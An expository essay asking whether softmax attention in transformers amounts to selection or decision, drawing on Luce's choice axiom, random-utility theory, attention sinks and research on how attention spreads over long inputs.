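# Softmax competition and attention sinks: does normalising attention amount to choosing?

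## How an attention head weighs tokens, and what choosing would require

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The network's layers revise these vectors, which the network then uses to predict the next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Information passes from one token to another only through attention heads, which compute, for each token, a weighted average of vectors from the tokens available to it.

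The weights in that average are never negative and always add up to one, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Softmax, the function that produces the weights, has also long been used to model how people choose among options, and papers on transformers often describe tokens as competing and heads as selecting. Yet trained heads often put most of their weight on a token that carries hardly any meaning, such as the marker that opens a text, which would be an odd choice. Is the competition a kind of selection, or even decision, or is it only a by-product of the division that makes the weights sum to one?

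### From scores to an output

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. A head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. In the 2017 transformer, the residual stream had 512 entries and the query, key and value had 64 each. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of all the visible tokens and averages their values.

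Suppose a text begins "The cat sat down" and an attention head is processing "sat". For each visible token, the head multiplies the query of "sat" and that token's key entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the square root of the number of entries (8 for 64 entries). The resulting score measures how well the query and key match. A head that links verbs to their subjects might produce scores something like 2 for "cat", 1 for "sat" itself and 0 for "The", though these numbers are made up. A causal mask excludes "down" by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity. A language model trains by predicting the next word, which would be too easy if its heads had access to that word.

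Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total. With sⱼ for the score of token j and aⱼ for its weight:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

| Token | Score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| sat | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| The | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| Total | | 11.107 | 1.000 |

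The head adds up 0.665 times the value of "cat", 0.245 times the value of "sat" and 0.090 times the value of "The". Another learned matrix converts the result back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the stream at "sat". All the heads in a layer do this in parallel, each with its own matrices, and their outputs are added together.

Elhage and colleagues stress that two parts of this computation are separable. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it moves from them. The 0.665 weight on "cat" therefore doesn't indicate what information about the cat reaches "sat", or how much.

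### What dividing by the total does

Normalisation here means only the division, which is the step in dispute. Layer normalisation, which rescales a token's whole vector, is a separate operation. Subtracting 10 from every score in the example gives −8, −9 and −10, whose exponentials are 0.000335, 0.000123 and 0.000045. Each exponential and their total have shrunk by the same factor of about 22,000, so the factor cancels in the division and the weights are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

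The weights therefore show only how well each token matches relative to the others. Three excellent matches and three hopeless ones produce the same weights if the gaps between the scores are the same. A proof in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) uses this invariance to show that lowering all the scores together can never lower the total weight on the tokens. The total before the division, 11.107 or 0.0005, does reflect how good the matches are overall, but the division discards that information. Training does not give the overall level of the scores any meaning either, because shifting them all equally leaves the output unchanged, and therefore also the errors that training corrects.

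If the score for "The" rises from 0 to 2, the weights become 0.422 for "cat", 0.155 for "sat" and 0.422 for "The". "cat" loses more than a third of its weight even though its own score hasn't changed. In general, a small rise ε in the score of token k lowers the weight of every other token j by about ε × aⱼ × aₖ. These other weights all shrink by the same proportion, so the largest of them falls the most.

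Every visible token gets some weight, because an exponential is always positive. A token whose score is 20 below the highest gets about two billionths of the top token's weight, which is negligible in practice. Only the mask, which sets a token's score to minus infinity, makes its weight exactly zero.

Temperature, a positive number T that divides every score before the exponentials, controls how sharply softmax favours the best match. *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (2017) gives this formula. At T = 2 the example's weights flatten to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. At T = 0.5 they sharpen to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and at T = 0.1 "cat" gets a weight of 0.99995. Very high temperatures give a plain average, and very low ones come close to picking only the top score.

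A standard attention head has no separate temperature setting, but two parts of it have the same effect. The first is the division of each score by the square root of the number of entries in the query. Vaswani and colleagues reason that if the entries of queries and keys are independent with variance 1, a product over 64 entries has variance 64, so scores of 8 or more would be routine without the division. They suspected that such scores push softmax into regions where gradients, the signals by which a network learns, become extremely small. The second is the length of the query vector. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Softmax Linear Attention* that a longer query multiplies every score and so sharpens the weights, which they read as a way of expressing confidence. Adding the same amount to every score, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged.

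A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to assign weight to some tokens even when nothing in the text is useful to it. An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention from many queries, regardless of its meaning. The most common sink is the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many models place first. A no-op is a head's output so close to zero that the residual stream stays almost unchanged. A sink can produce a no-op if its value vector is very short, because even a large weight on that vector adds little to the head's output.

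### Selecting is less than deciding

Elhage and colleagues remark in passing that a token "has decided how much to attend" to another. The word is easy to use loosely like this, but philosophers of action use it more strictly. *Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd 2014) sets out a widely held account, due to Alfred Mele, on which deciding to do something is actively forming an intention to do it. Until then, the options are open. The person intends to decide what to do, but rarely intends to decide on a particular option. Deliberation comes before the decision and can change the person's preferences. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) describe the capacity behind deliberation as one for resolving, through reflection, the question of what one is to do.

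One of Shepherd's examples comes from basketball. Near the end of a game in the 1987 NBA finals, Magic Johnson had an open shot, but he was a bit far out and there were six seconds left, which was too much time. He decided not to shoot, and four seconds later he took a shot from much closer. Johnson had options, including not shooting, and he had reasons that bore on winning.

Not everyone accepts the "actively" in Mele's account. Galen Strawson takes most decisions to be a kind of rational reflex, and Wayne Wu is open to treating them as the automatic end of a longer process of deliberation. Shepherd argues against this view. The disagreement matters for attention heads because the simplest objection to saying that they choose is that they operate automatically. If Strawson is right, a process can be automatic and still be a decision. Even on the passive view, though, a decision leaves the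 person with an intention, and reasons led to it.

By the full account, an attention head does not choose, because a weighted average involves no intention. That would settle the question without examining any model, so two less demanding definitions are more useful. Selection is a process that lets some inputs shape the result and keeps others from shaping it. A decision is a selection that commits to an option because of how that option rates against some end. A coin-sorting machine selects but does not decide, because it does not rate any coin as better than another for a purpose. A chess program that rates the available moves by its prospects of winning and plays the best one does decide in this sense, so the definition does not rule out machines.

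### Five questions for any attention head

1. Do the options compete? With softmax the answer on paper is yes, since raising one score lowers every other weight. What remains open is whether a trained model depends on that, or would do as well without it.

2. Are the losers excluded from the result? In the example they are not: "The" has the worst score and still supplies 9% of the average. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, observes that such an average passes on interference as faithfully as signal. Other rules are stricter. Sparsemax, a sparse relative of softmax, finds the set of weights closest to the scores among all those that are non-negative and sum to one. For scores of 2, 1 and 0 it returns exactly 1, 0 and 0.

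3. Can the head take none? This is a different matter from excluding losers. As *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* (2026) notes, sparsemax and the related rule entmax can give individual tokens a weight of zero, but never all of them at once. Wang calls the missing ability abstention, and Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, describe softmax as lacking a "null" option when no key fits. Johnson had one. Whether a large weight on a token with a tiny value vector amounts to having one too is less clear.

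4. Does the most-weighted token determine the output? It need not. Each token contributes its weight times its value vector, so the value norm, the length of that vector, counts as much as the weight does (Wang credits the observation to Kobayashi and colleagues in 2020). If the value of "cat" has length 0.1 and that of "The" has length 10, then "cat" contributes a vector of length 0.07 and "The" one of length 0.9, on less than a seventh of the weight.

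5. Do the scores evaluate options against an end? Vaswani and colleagues use the neutral term "compatibility function" for the rule that matches queries and keys. A key is compatible with a lock, and nobody would say that the lock has evaluated it. If there is an end here, the obvious candidate is the one that training supplies, which is to predict the text well.

To count as selection, attention must exclude some tokens, or nearly exclude them, and the token with the most weight must matter to the output. A decision also requires the weighing to come to an end. Neither definition strictly requires the ability to take none of the options, but a process that must always take something, however bad the options, has a weaker claim to be choosing among them.

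### A selection mechanism, or only arithmetic

Several papers treat softmax as a selection mechanism. Xu and colleagues put this most bluntly, saying that the denominator forces tokens to compete for a limited total, which lets a model focus on a few relevant tokens and suppress the rest. They contrast this with linear attention, a variant that omits the denominator and needs less compute. There, a token's weight depends only on its own match, and other tokens' matches can't lower it. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make a similar diagnosis in *Don't Read Everything*. In plain linear attention, every past token contributes to the output, and the many others drown out the useful one. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the division, because linear attention usually drops the exponential too, and that loss could be what blurs the focus.

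In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) study a single softmax attention unit that must assign one of two labels to each input. They score each token by how far its value pushes the output towards the correct label, and prove that, from a suitable starting point, gradient descent turns the query in a direction that separates the better tokens from the rest. This is the nearest thing to a yes on the question about ends, since training brings the match between query and key into line with how useful the token is. With several inputs, however, gradient descent may settle on tokens that outscore only their closest rivals. The unit also picks out one token exactly only in the limit, as its parameters grow without bound, so any real training run leaves a blend.

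The opposing view is that the competition is only arithmetic, and Le and colleagues supply a premise for it. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives log aⱼ = sⱼ − log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)). The last term is the same for every token, so the division subtracts the same number from all the scores and cannot change their ranking. The token with the largest weight therefore already had the highest score before the division.

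The argument also applies to the output. Before the division, the head's output in the example is a sum of 7.389 of "cat", 2.718 of "sat" and 1 of "The". Dividing by 11.107 changes the sum's length but not its direction or proportions. On this reading, normalisation keeps numbers in bounds, and *Rethinking Attention* (2024) offers a theorem to that effect. For N tokens, softmax limits the overall size of the table of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) to at most √N, which keeps gradients from becoming excessively large. Sinks are also consistent with this reading, since *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes them as "a direct consequence of the normalization geometry".

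If that is all normalisation does, something else should be able to do it. In *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) treat the sum-to-one rule as a restriction because it confines the output to the region spanned by the value vectors. They trained small networks to point to one item in a sequence of 128: the smallest, the first or the largest, depending on the input. Every design they tried learned the task under some settings, including one that used the raw scores as weights, but the softmax designs worked under a narrower range of settings than the alternatives. This suggests that softmax isn't indispensable for picking out an item, at least in small networks on an artificial task. It is weaker evidence about whether competition is needed, because their preferred replacement, which subtracts the mean of the scores and divides by their standard deviation,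 also fixes the total of the weights for a given sequence length, though it allows negative ones.

A defender of the selection view can fairly reply that the length of a head's output matters, because it is added to the outputs of many other heads. When the score for "The" rises to 2, the contribution of "cat" to the residual stream falls from 0.665 to 0.422 times its value vector. Without the division, it would not change. The two views therefore lead to different predictions. If softmax selects by making tokens compete, networks without the division should be worse at finding one relevant item among many. If the competition is only arithmetic, those networks should do about as well once something else keeps their outputs in bounds, and the sinks should disappear along with the constraint that produced them.

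## Luce's choice axiom: attention's formula as a theory of choice

Softmax was used to model choice long before transformers existed. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave its best-known justification in 1959, based on a single assumption about odds, and economists later derived the same formula in a different way. An attention head applies this formula to tokens, so perhaps it chooses among them. Whether this follows depends on the assumptions about the chooser that underlie the formula.

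### The axiom and the ratio rule

A choice rule is a function that takes a set of options and gives the probability of choosing each. Luce's axiom requires that the odds between two options not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose a diner orders soup twice as often as salad when those are the only starters. If the restaurant adds a pâté, the diner may order both less often, but must still order soup twice as often as salad. This property is also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

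The formula follows in a few lines, provided that every option has some chance. Pick any option r as a reference and let v(j) be the odds of option j against r. By the axiom, these odds are the same in every set, so v(j) is a fixed number that belongs to the option. The odds of j against k are then v(j)/v(k) wherever both appear. Since the probabilities must add up to one, only one rule is possible:

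P(j) = v(j) / (v(1) + v(2) + … + v(n))

Softmax is this ratio rule with v(j) = exp(sⱼ). When one attention weight is divided by another, the denominators cancel:

aⱼ / aₖ = exp(sⱼ − sₖ)

The ratio of two attention weights depends only on their two scores. In the earlier example, "cat" had a score of 2 and "sat" a score of 1, so the weight of "cat" is e (about 2.718) times that of "sat". If a mask removes "The", the two weights become 0.731 and 0.269, but their ratio stays the same.

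Luce's axiom doesn't explain the exponential, because any positive number can be written as an exponential. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential from a stronger assumption, that the odds between two options are a function ψ(d) of only the difference d between their values. The odds of a against b, times the odds of b against c, must equal the odds of a against c, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. The argument needs at least three options, because with two there is no other option that could affect the odds. Luce wanted to model people, whereas Pitis proposes the axiom as a standard for designing artificial agents.

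Competition under the axiom is rather mild, because a new token takes weight from all the others in proportion and leaves the ratio between any two of them unchanged. Competition is stronger under sparsemax, a sparse relative of softmax. For scores of 0.5 and 0, sparsemax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which are odds of three to one. Adding a third token with a score of 0.5 changes the weights to 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the second token loses all its weight. Pitis measured such effects in a family of rules that includes both softmax and sparsemax, by fixing two options' values and redrawing the values of the others 500 times. The odds between the two stayed constant only under softmax.

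That is awkward for the selection view, because the best-established rule in the theory of choice cannot fully rule out any option.

### Noise and entropy

In the version associated with the economist Daniel McFadden, people choose whatever they like best, but their liking is partly random. A commuter's liking for option j is a predictable score sⱼ plus noise gⱼ, and the commuter takes the option with the highest total. Suppose the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest of many random values, so each term falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

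For option j to win with a total of x, every other total must be below x. Let Z stand for exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ), the softmax denominator. Multiplying the probability density of j's total at x by the probabilities that the others fall short gives

exp(sⱼ) × exp(−x) × exp(−Z × exp(−x))

Integrating this over all x gives exp(sⱼ)/Z, which is softmax. Pitis credits John Yellott with showing in 1977 that, with three or more options and independent noise from one common distribution, only Gumbel noise produces choices that satisfy Luce's axiom.

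Other kinds of randomness easily violate the axiom. In an example from Pitis, option a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, option b is worth 0 or 4, and an agent draws a value for each and takes the higher. Option a wins in three of the four combinations, so its odds against b are three to one. Adding an option c that is always worth 3 lowers those odds to two to one, because a now wins in two combinations and b in one.

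Softmax also solves an optimisation problem. The entropy of a set of weights p is −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ). It is zero when one token has all the weight and highest when all the weights are equal. Among all non-negative weights that add up to one, softmax gives those with the highest sum of expected score and entropy. To see why, note that sⱼ = log aⱼ + log Z. Substituting this shows that the sum for any weights p equals log Z minus the relative entropy of p from the softmax weights, a measure of distance that is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The example's scores of 2, 1 and 0 give:

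| Weights | Expected score | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on "cat" | 2.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 |
| Equal | 1.000 | 1.099 | 2.099 |
| Softmax | 1.575 | 0.832 | 2.408 |

Multiplying the entropy by T gives softmax at temperature T.

Pitis derives the entropy term from further axioms and interprets it as the value of being able to choose rather than having an outcome imposed. On this account log Z, which is 2.408 here, is what the whole menu is worth to the agent. A chooser would need that number to judge whether to choose from the menu or take nothing, but an attention head discards it when it divides by Z. A head therefore carries out, at most, the part of the theory that concerns choosing within a menu.

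### Red buses and blue buses

The standard objection to Luce's axiom goes back to Gérard Debreu in 1960, and later writers recast it as an example about buses. A commuter who doesn't care whether she drives or takes the red bus does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. The axiom requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay even, and the two buses are equally attractive, so she would now choose each of the three options a third of the time. A real commuter would presumably go on driving half the time.

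Attention weights behave in the same way. Two tokens with equal scores get 1/2 each. If a copy of one of them appears, with the same score and value vector, all three get 1/3, and the duplicated content makes up 2/3 of the head's output. In a larger example from Pitis, a language model picks among 11 equally good answers, ten of them paraphrases of each other. Softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the remaining answer 9%.

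Economists' remedy is the nested logit model, which, unlike a standard attention head, puts similar options into groups. It treats a choice as picking a group first and then an option within it. A parameter controls how far an option takes probability from others in its group rather than from options outside it. At one extreme the model is ordinary softmax and the buses together get 2/3, while at the other they share the 1/2 that a single bus would have had.

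The bus problem shows that softmax is a poor model of some choices, but a head that follows it could still be choosing, if clumsily. People break the axiom too. When a shop sells a small drink for $3 and a large one for $5.10, adding a medium at $5 can make the large look like a bargain, which changes the odds between large and small. The bus problem also shows that a head's options are positions in the text, not the things the text mentions. Counting copies separately may even help a head, since a word that a text repeats is often important to the text.

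The axiom also holds only within a single head, once the scores are fixed, so the model as a whole does not satisfy it. In a deep transformer, an extra word near the start of a text changes the vectors of the tokens after it, which changes the queries and keys that later layers compute. This can shift the odds between two later tokens.

### Attention derived from a choice among competitors

Greco (2026), in *Emergence of the Transformer Architecture as the Score of Entropic Laws*, uses the axiom to derive the attention head. Greco looks for a statistical model of language in which a softmax head would be the natural way to predict the next token. Tokens are points on a sphere, because layer normalisation gives their vectors a fixed length, up to a learned scale. Greco starts with a language that has no structure, where a sentence is a random number of tokens scattered evenly and independently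 over the sphere. Greco then changes this model as little as possible, as measured by relative entropy, until its sentences match real ones on the average of some chosen statistic, and the resulting model depends on that choice.

If a statistic adds up one number per token, the tokens remain independent and the context has no effect on the next token. The natural next step is to add up one number h(x, y) for each pair of tokens. Each earlier token then pushes the next token in some direction, and the total push is the sum. These pushes don't compete, because the total push is the slope of the statistic as the next token moves, and each term in that slope depends only on the next token and one earlier token. Adding another earlier token therefore adds another push without changing the others, apart from a scaling by sentence length that affects them all equally.

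Greco shows that this holds even if h is the exponential of the match between query and key, which amounts to softmax without its denominator. If the statistic is the covariance of the tokens, the result is cruder still, because the context affects the next token only through the average of the earlier tokens.

Language isn't like this, in Greco's view, because a token's role depends on which other tokens it relates to, "by a choice among competitors". Greco therefore builds a statistic in which each token, acting as a query, chooses a key from the sentence, and assumes that the choice satisfies Luce's axiom, "the weakest form of competition" in this setting. The axiom gives softmax with an unknown function of query and key in the exponent, which Greco expands into a series of terms of increasing complexity:

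- Terms that depend only on the query cancel in the division.
- Terms that depend only on the key favour that key equally for every query. Greco regards them as a bias "without relational content" and sets them to zero.
- The simplest term that depends on both multiplies query and key through a matrix, which is how an attention head computes its scores. Greco keeps this term and drops the more complicated ones.

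For ordered sentences with a causal mask, Greco pairs what each token attends to with the token that comes next. In the resulting model, the next token's log-probability rises fastest in the direction given by the output of one masked attention head, up to a scaling and a projection onto the sphere. Using several choice rules at once gives several heads.

The derivation covers one layer, and Greco says it doesn't explain why transformers stack many. Greco also calls dropping the complicated terms a modelling choice, since the simplest term need not be the largest. For the question of whether heads choose, the main limitation is that Greco assumes relations between words take the form of a choice, then derives attention from that assumption. Someone who thinks softmax only does arithmetic could accept every step of the proof. Greco also agrees with them that dividing the unnormalised sum by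 its total leaves its direction unchanged.

The terms Greco sets to zero also matter here, because a bias towards one key for every query would turn that key's token into an attention sink. A real head can produce the same effect through the term Greco keeps, if all its queries share a common direction and the sink's key lines up with it. So the derivation best fits heads that relate words to each other, and it leaves out attention sinks, which make the idea of choosing seem odd.

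### A budget to spend on values

*Selection-as-Nonlinearity*, a paper by Cai, Yuan and colleagues at the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, interprets attention as selection in response to a practical puzzle. Transformers alternate attention with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Image models become markedly less accurate without the feed-forward layers, although in theory attention can represent just as much. In the paper's account, each query distributes a total weight of one across value vectors that all queries share.

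The most useful part of the paper for present purposes is a formula for how training changes a score. Let y be the head's output for one query and g the gradient of the model's error with respect to y. If the score of token j rises slightly, the error changes at the rate

aⱼ × g · (vⱼ − y)

where vⱼ is the token's value vector. Training therefore raises a token's score if moving the output from the current average towards that token's value would reduce the error, and lowers the score if it would increase the error.

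Without the division, a head's weights are exp(sⱼ) and the rate is exp(sⱼ) × g · vⱼ, so training raises the score of any token that helps, even if others help far more. The division makes the training signal comparative. With softmax, the signals for all the tokens also add up to zero, so to first order training can only favour some tokens at the expense of others. This supports the selection view, because the division affects what a head learns as well as the size of its output.

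Cai and colleagues go further and describe attention as a cooperative game in which the queries are the players. Their proof needs little more than that the model's total error is a sum of one error per query. This is true of a great many systems, so describing attention as a game adds less than the formula does. They do show that sharing values creates a conflict, because no single update can help two queries that need opposite changes to the same value vector. Their remedy adjusts the budgets and gives each token a private copy of its value, outside the budget. It raised the accuracy of a small model, Swin-Tiny, on the ImageNet image-classification benchmark from 81.3% to 82.7%, or to 82.1% without the private copies. Loosening the sum-to-one rule evidently helps an image model, but the improvement is weak evidence for the theory that inspired the design.

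*Computational theories of attention in decision making* (2026), a psychology conference talk, proposes something similar for people, that attention is "a process of choice". In this proposal, selection works by turning signals up or down, and normalisation is a constraint on processing. If an attention head worked the same way, the exponentiated scores would select and the denominator would only constrain processing.

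### Molecules and aims

Physicists know the same formula as the Boltzmann distribution. At temperature T, the probability that a molecule is in a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is a constant. If two states differ in energy by kT, the molecule is 2.718 times as likely to be in the lower one, the same odds as "cat" over "sat". Adding a third state doesn't change those odds. Molecules therefore satisfy Luce's axiom exactly without choosing anything, so satisfying it isn't enough to make a process a choice. Nor is it necessary, since people often violate the axiom when they choose.

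Pitis collects derivations of softmax from choice theory, economics and information theory, and takes their agreement as a sign that the formula is important. It may well be, but each additional independent derivation makes it harder to infer from softmax's use in a transformer which derivation applies there.

The best reply is that a molecule's energies serve no purpose, whereas the scores in a head's exponent come from training. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved for a simplified attention unit that training can turn the query towards the more useful tokens. This is a real difference between heads and molecules, but it bases the case for choice on the scores rather than on softmax. Training would also shape the scores of a head without a denominator, though not in the same comparative way.

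The entropy derivation is open to a related complaint, since it describes the weights that a head produces rather than a goal that the head pursues. A head computes exponentials and divides by their sum, without comparing possible sets of weights. The average of a list of numbers also solves an optimisation problem, since it is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them, but a calculator that works out an average isn't trying to minimise that distance. Nor is there a fact about how much a head "cares" about entropy relative to score. As Pitis notes, choices reveal only the ratio of the scale of the values to the temperature. Doubling both the scores and the temperature leaves the weights unchanged.

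A defender can answer that economists don't look inside the chooser either. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, uses softmax to measure how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The measure runs from zero for random choice to infinity for perfect maximisation, and Helzner explicitly attributes no particular internal computation to the agent. The test cases include the language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sorted insurance claims and chose between gambles. By this standard, an attention head could count as pursuing an aim without holding that aim internally.

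It's fair to grant that much, but the comparison fails at an earlier step. Helzner starts from actual choices and fits softmax to them, whereas an attention head has softmax weights from the start but no choices.

### Averaging and drawing

In the random-utility model, the commuter chooses by comparing the noisy totals and taking the highest. Softmax only gives the probability that each option wins. A head uses these probabilities as proportions in a blend, without adding noise or picking a winner. Greco accordingly defines a head's output as the expected value of the key that the query would choose. A commuter who takes the bus two mornings out of three still takes only one vehicle each morning, whereas a head with a weight of 0.665 on "cat" draws about two-thirds of its blend from "cat" and the rest from the other tokens.

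Hard attention does draw a single item, using the weights as probabilities. Kelvin Xu and colleagues tried both hard and soft attention in *Show, Attend and Tell*, a 2015 paper on image captioning. For each word of the caption, the hard version draws one location in the image and passes on only that location's features. The soft version takes a weighted average over all the locations, as a transformer's heads do with tokens. The soft version is easier to train because a small change in a score slightly changes the average, which gives training a gradient to follow. The same change usually leaves the drawn location unchanged, so the hard version has to estimate its gradient from random samples.

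Generating text with a language model also involves a draw. At the end of each pass, a softmax over the whole vocabulary gives a probability for every possible next token. In ordinary sampling, the software running the model draws one token, adds it to the text and discards the rest, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, describe a way to make the draw that implements McFadden's model by adding Gumbel noise to each token's log-probability and taking the token with the highest result. This softmax serves as a choice rule, and the draw makes the commitment that a decision requires. An attention head also computes a softmax, but it doesn't draw from it.

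The best answer to this objection is that a blend can work like a choice if whatever receives it responds only to the largest component. Wu and colleagues found something of this kind in "soft thinking", where a model reasons without drawing tokens and instead receives, at each step, a probability-weighted average of the likely tokens' vectors. Advocates hoped that this would let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once. In tests of three 32-billion-parameter models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, the models' average scores were 6.4, 3.8 and 2.3 points lower than with ordinary sampling.

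The reason appears to be that the models hardly used the blend. Their next predictions were almost the same as if they had received only the most likely token. Wu and colleagues also mixed pairs of tokens that led to different continuations, in proportions of 60 to 40. Signs of both continuations grew over the first two or three layers, then the leading one dominated as the other faded. Adding Gumbel noise before blending, which allowed a different token to have the largest weight, raised scores slightly above those for ordinary sampling.

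So the layers that receive an average can turn it into something close to a selection of one option. Those experiments blended the vectors that enter a model, though, and a head's output is a different kind of blend, which the network adds to the residual stream along with many others. Even if the same thing happens there, softmax only gives one option a larger weight, and the selection happens in the later layers. *Free Energy Mixer* (2026) adds a selection step to attention itself. Its design starts from the usual weights but also uses the values, and as a learned setting increases, it moves from averaging to selecting separately for each entry of the value vector. It outperformed strong baselines on language, images and time series.

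A simpler reply works when one score is far above the rest. At a temperature of 0.1, "cat" had a weight of 0.99995, so a head that drew one token at random according to the weights would pick something else about once in 20,000 draws. Averaging and drawing then give practically the same result. The objection applies fully only to heads that spread their weight over many tokens.

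## Finding one item among many: how sharply softmax can select

How widely a head spreads its weight depends partly on the length of the text. Each additional token, even an irrelevant one, adds the exponential of its score to the denominator, so the best match needs a larger lead in score to keep nearly all the weight.

### Picking the largest item

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) studied this in *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)* with a very simple selection task. Each item in a set has a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten labels, also chosen at random. The network has to give the label of the item with the highest priority. Small feed-forward networks process each item separately, a single attention head combines the items, and another feed-forward network processes the head's output. Because the items are combined only in the head, its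 weights show directly which items the answer depends on.

The researchers trained the network on sets of 5 to 16 items and then tested it on larger ones, with priorities from the same range. With 16 items, the head put its weight cleanly on the item with the highest priority. As they kept doubling the number of items, the weight spread towards an even distribution. At 256 items, accuracy was 81.3%. A correction that sharpens the weights helped a little, but accuracy with it still fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 57.7% at 1,024 and 14.0% at 16,384. Guessing would score 10%. Attention also spread out in the first layer of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, when they asked it for the largest number in increasingly long lists.

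Accuracy falls partly because of softmax and partly because the task itself gets harder with more items. With n random priorities, the top two are on average 1/(n + 1) apart, which is 0.059 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. A network whose scores are slightly off will then often rank the wrong item first, though a blend still contains some of the right one. Veličković and colleagues point out that taking only the top scorer, by setting the temperature to zero, would therefore lower accuracy.

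### Why the weights shrink

The spreading is inevitable if the scores stay within fixed limits. Suppose every score lies between m and M, and the temperature is T. The numerator of any weight is at most exp(M/T). The denominator is a sum of n exponentials, each at least exp(m/T), so it is at least n × exp(m/T). Therefore

aⱼ ≤ exp((M − m)/T) / n

Swapping m and M gives a lower limit of exp(−(M − m)/T)/n. As n grows, every weight, including the largest, shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/n.

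In a transformer with a finite vocabulary, the scores stay within fixed limits because there are only finitely many starting vectors, each layer transforms them continuously, and an average of value vectors can't leave the region those vectors span. Veličković and colleagues conclude that every softmax head in such a model must spread its weight, given enough tokens.

Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, prove the same for any rule that turns each score into a positive number by a fixed smooth function and then divides by the total, so the result doesn't depend on the exponential. Veličković and colleagues list dropping the division as a possible solution, though they warn that it makes ranking items harder. But the division doesn't change the proportions of the blend, so the other tokens would outweigh the top one just as much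 without it. How much the top token stands out depends on how far its exponential exceeds the sum of the others.

### How big a lead a token needs

Suppose one token has score s and the other n − 1 tokens all score zero. The first token gets 0.9 of the weight when exp(s)/(exp(s) + n − 1) = 0.9, so s = log(9(n − 1)), where log is the natural logarithm. A score of 4.9 is just enough when n = 16, and the last column below shows how much weight a token with that score gets as n changes.

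| Tokens | Score needed for a weight of 0.9 | Weight with a score of 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.9 | 0.900 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 0.118 |
| 16,384 | 11.9 | 0.008 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 0.0001 |

The required score rises slowly, by 2.3 for every tenfold increase in the number of tokens. If a query and a key have 64 entries of typical size 1, each vector's length is about 8. When the two point in the same direction, their score is 64/8 = 8, enough for a weight of 0.9 among about 330 tokens. For the same weight among a million tokens, both vectors would have to be about 40% longer. If the other tokens' scores vary around zero with variance 1, as Vaswani and colleagues assumed, the required score rises by roughly another 0.5.

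So the lemma by itself doesn't rule out sharp selection at any length in current use. When scores span a range of 16, its upper limit on a weight among a million tokens is 8.9, which has no effect because weights can't exceed 1. But a trained head has only the lead its training gave it, and training on sets of at most 16 items gives little reward for raising that lead from 5 to 12. Veličković and colleagues also penalised large parameters during training, and they prove that the size of a head's query and key matrices limits the spread of its scores.

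### Lowering the temperature as the text grows

One remedy is to sharpen softmax on longer texts. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) multiplies every score by c × log n, where n is the number of visible tokens and c is a number that each head learns. Nakanishi chose this form after letting a model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for every length up to 1,024 and finding that the multipliers closely followed a logarithm.

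The algebra makes this plausible. If the top token's score exceeds another's by d, the ratio of their weights becomes exp(c × log n × d), which is n to the power c × d. There are only n − 1 other tokens, so a token that outscores them all by more than 1/c gets nearly all the weight, however long the text. In one of Nakanishi's examples, the top token scores 3, all others score −2 and c is 0.43. Among 1,000 tokens, softmax gives the top token a weight of 0.129 and Scalable-Softmax gives it 0.9996. Among a million, softmax gives it 0.00015 and Scalable-Softmax gives it a weight even closer to 1. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tables of data, cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that scaling by log n is necessary to keep attention sharp.

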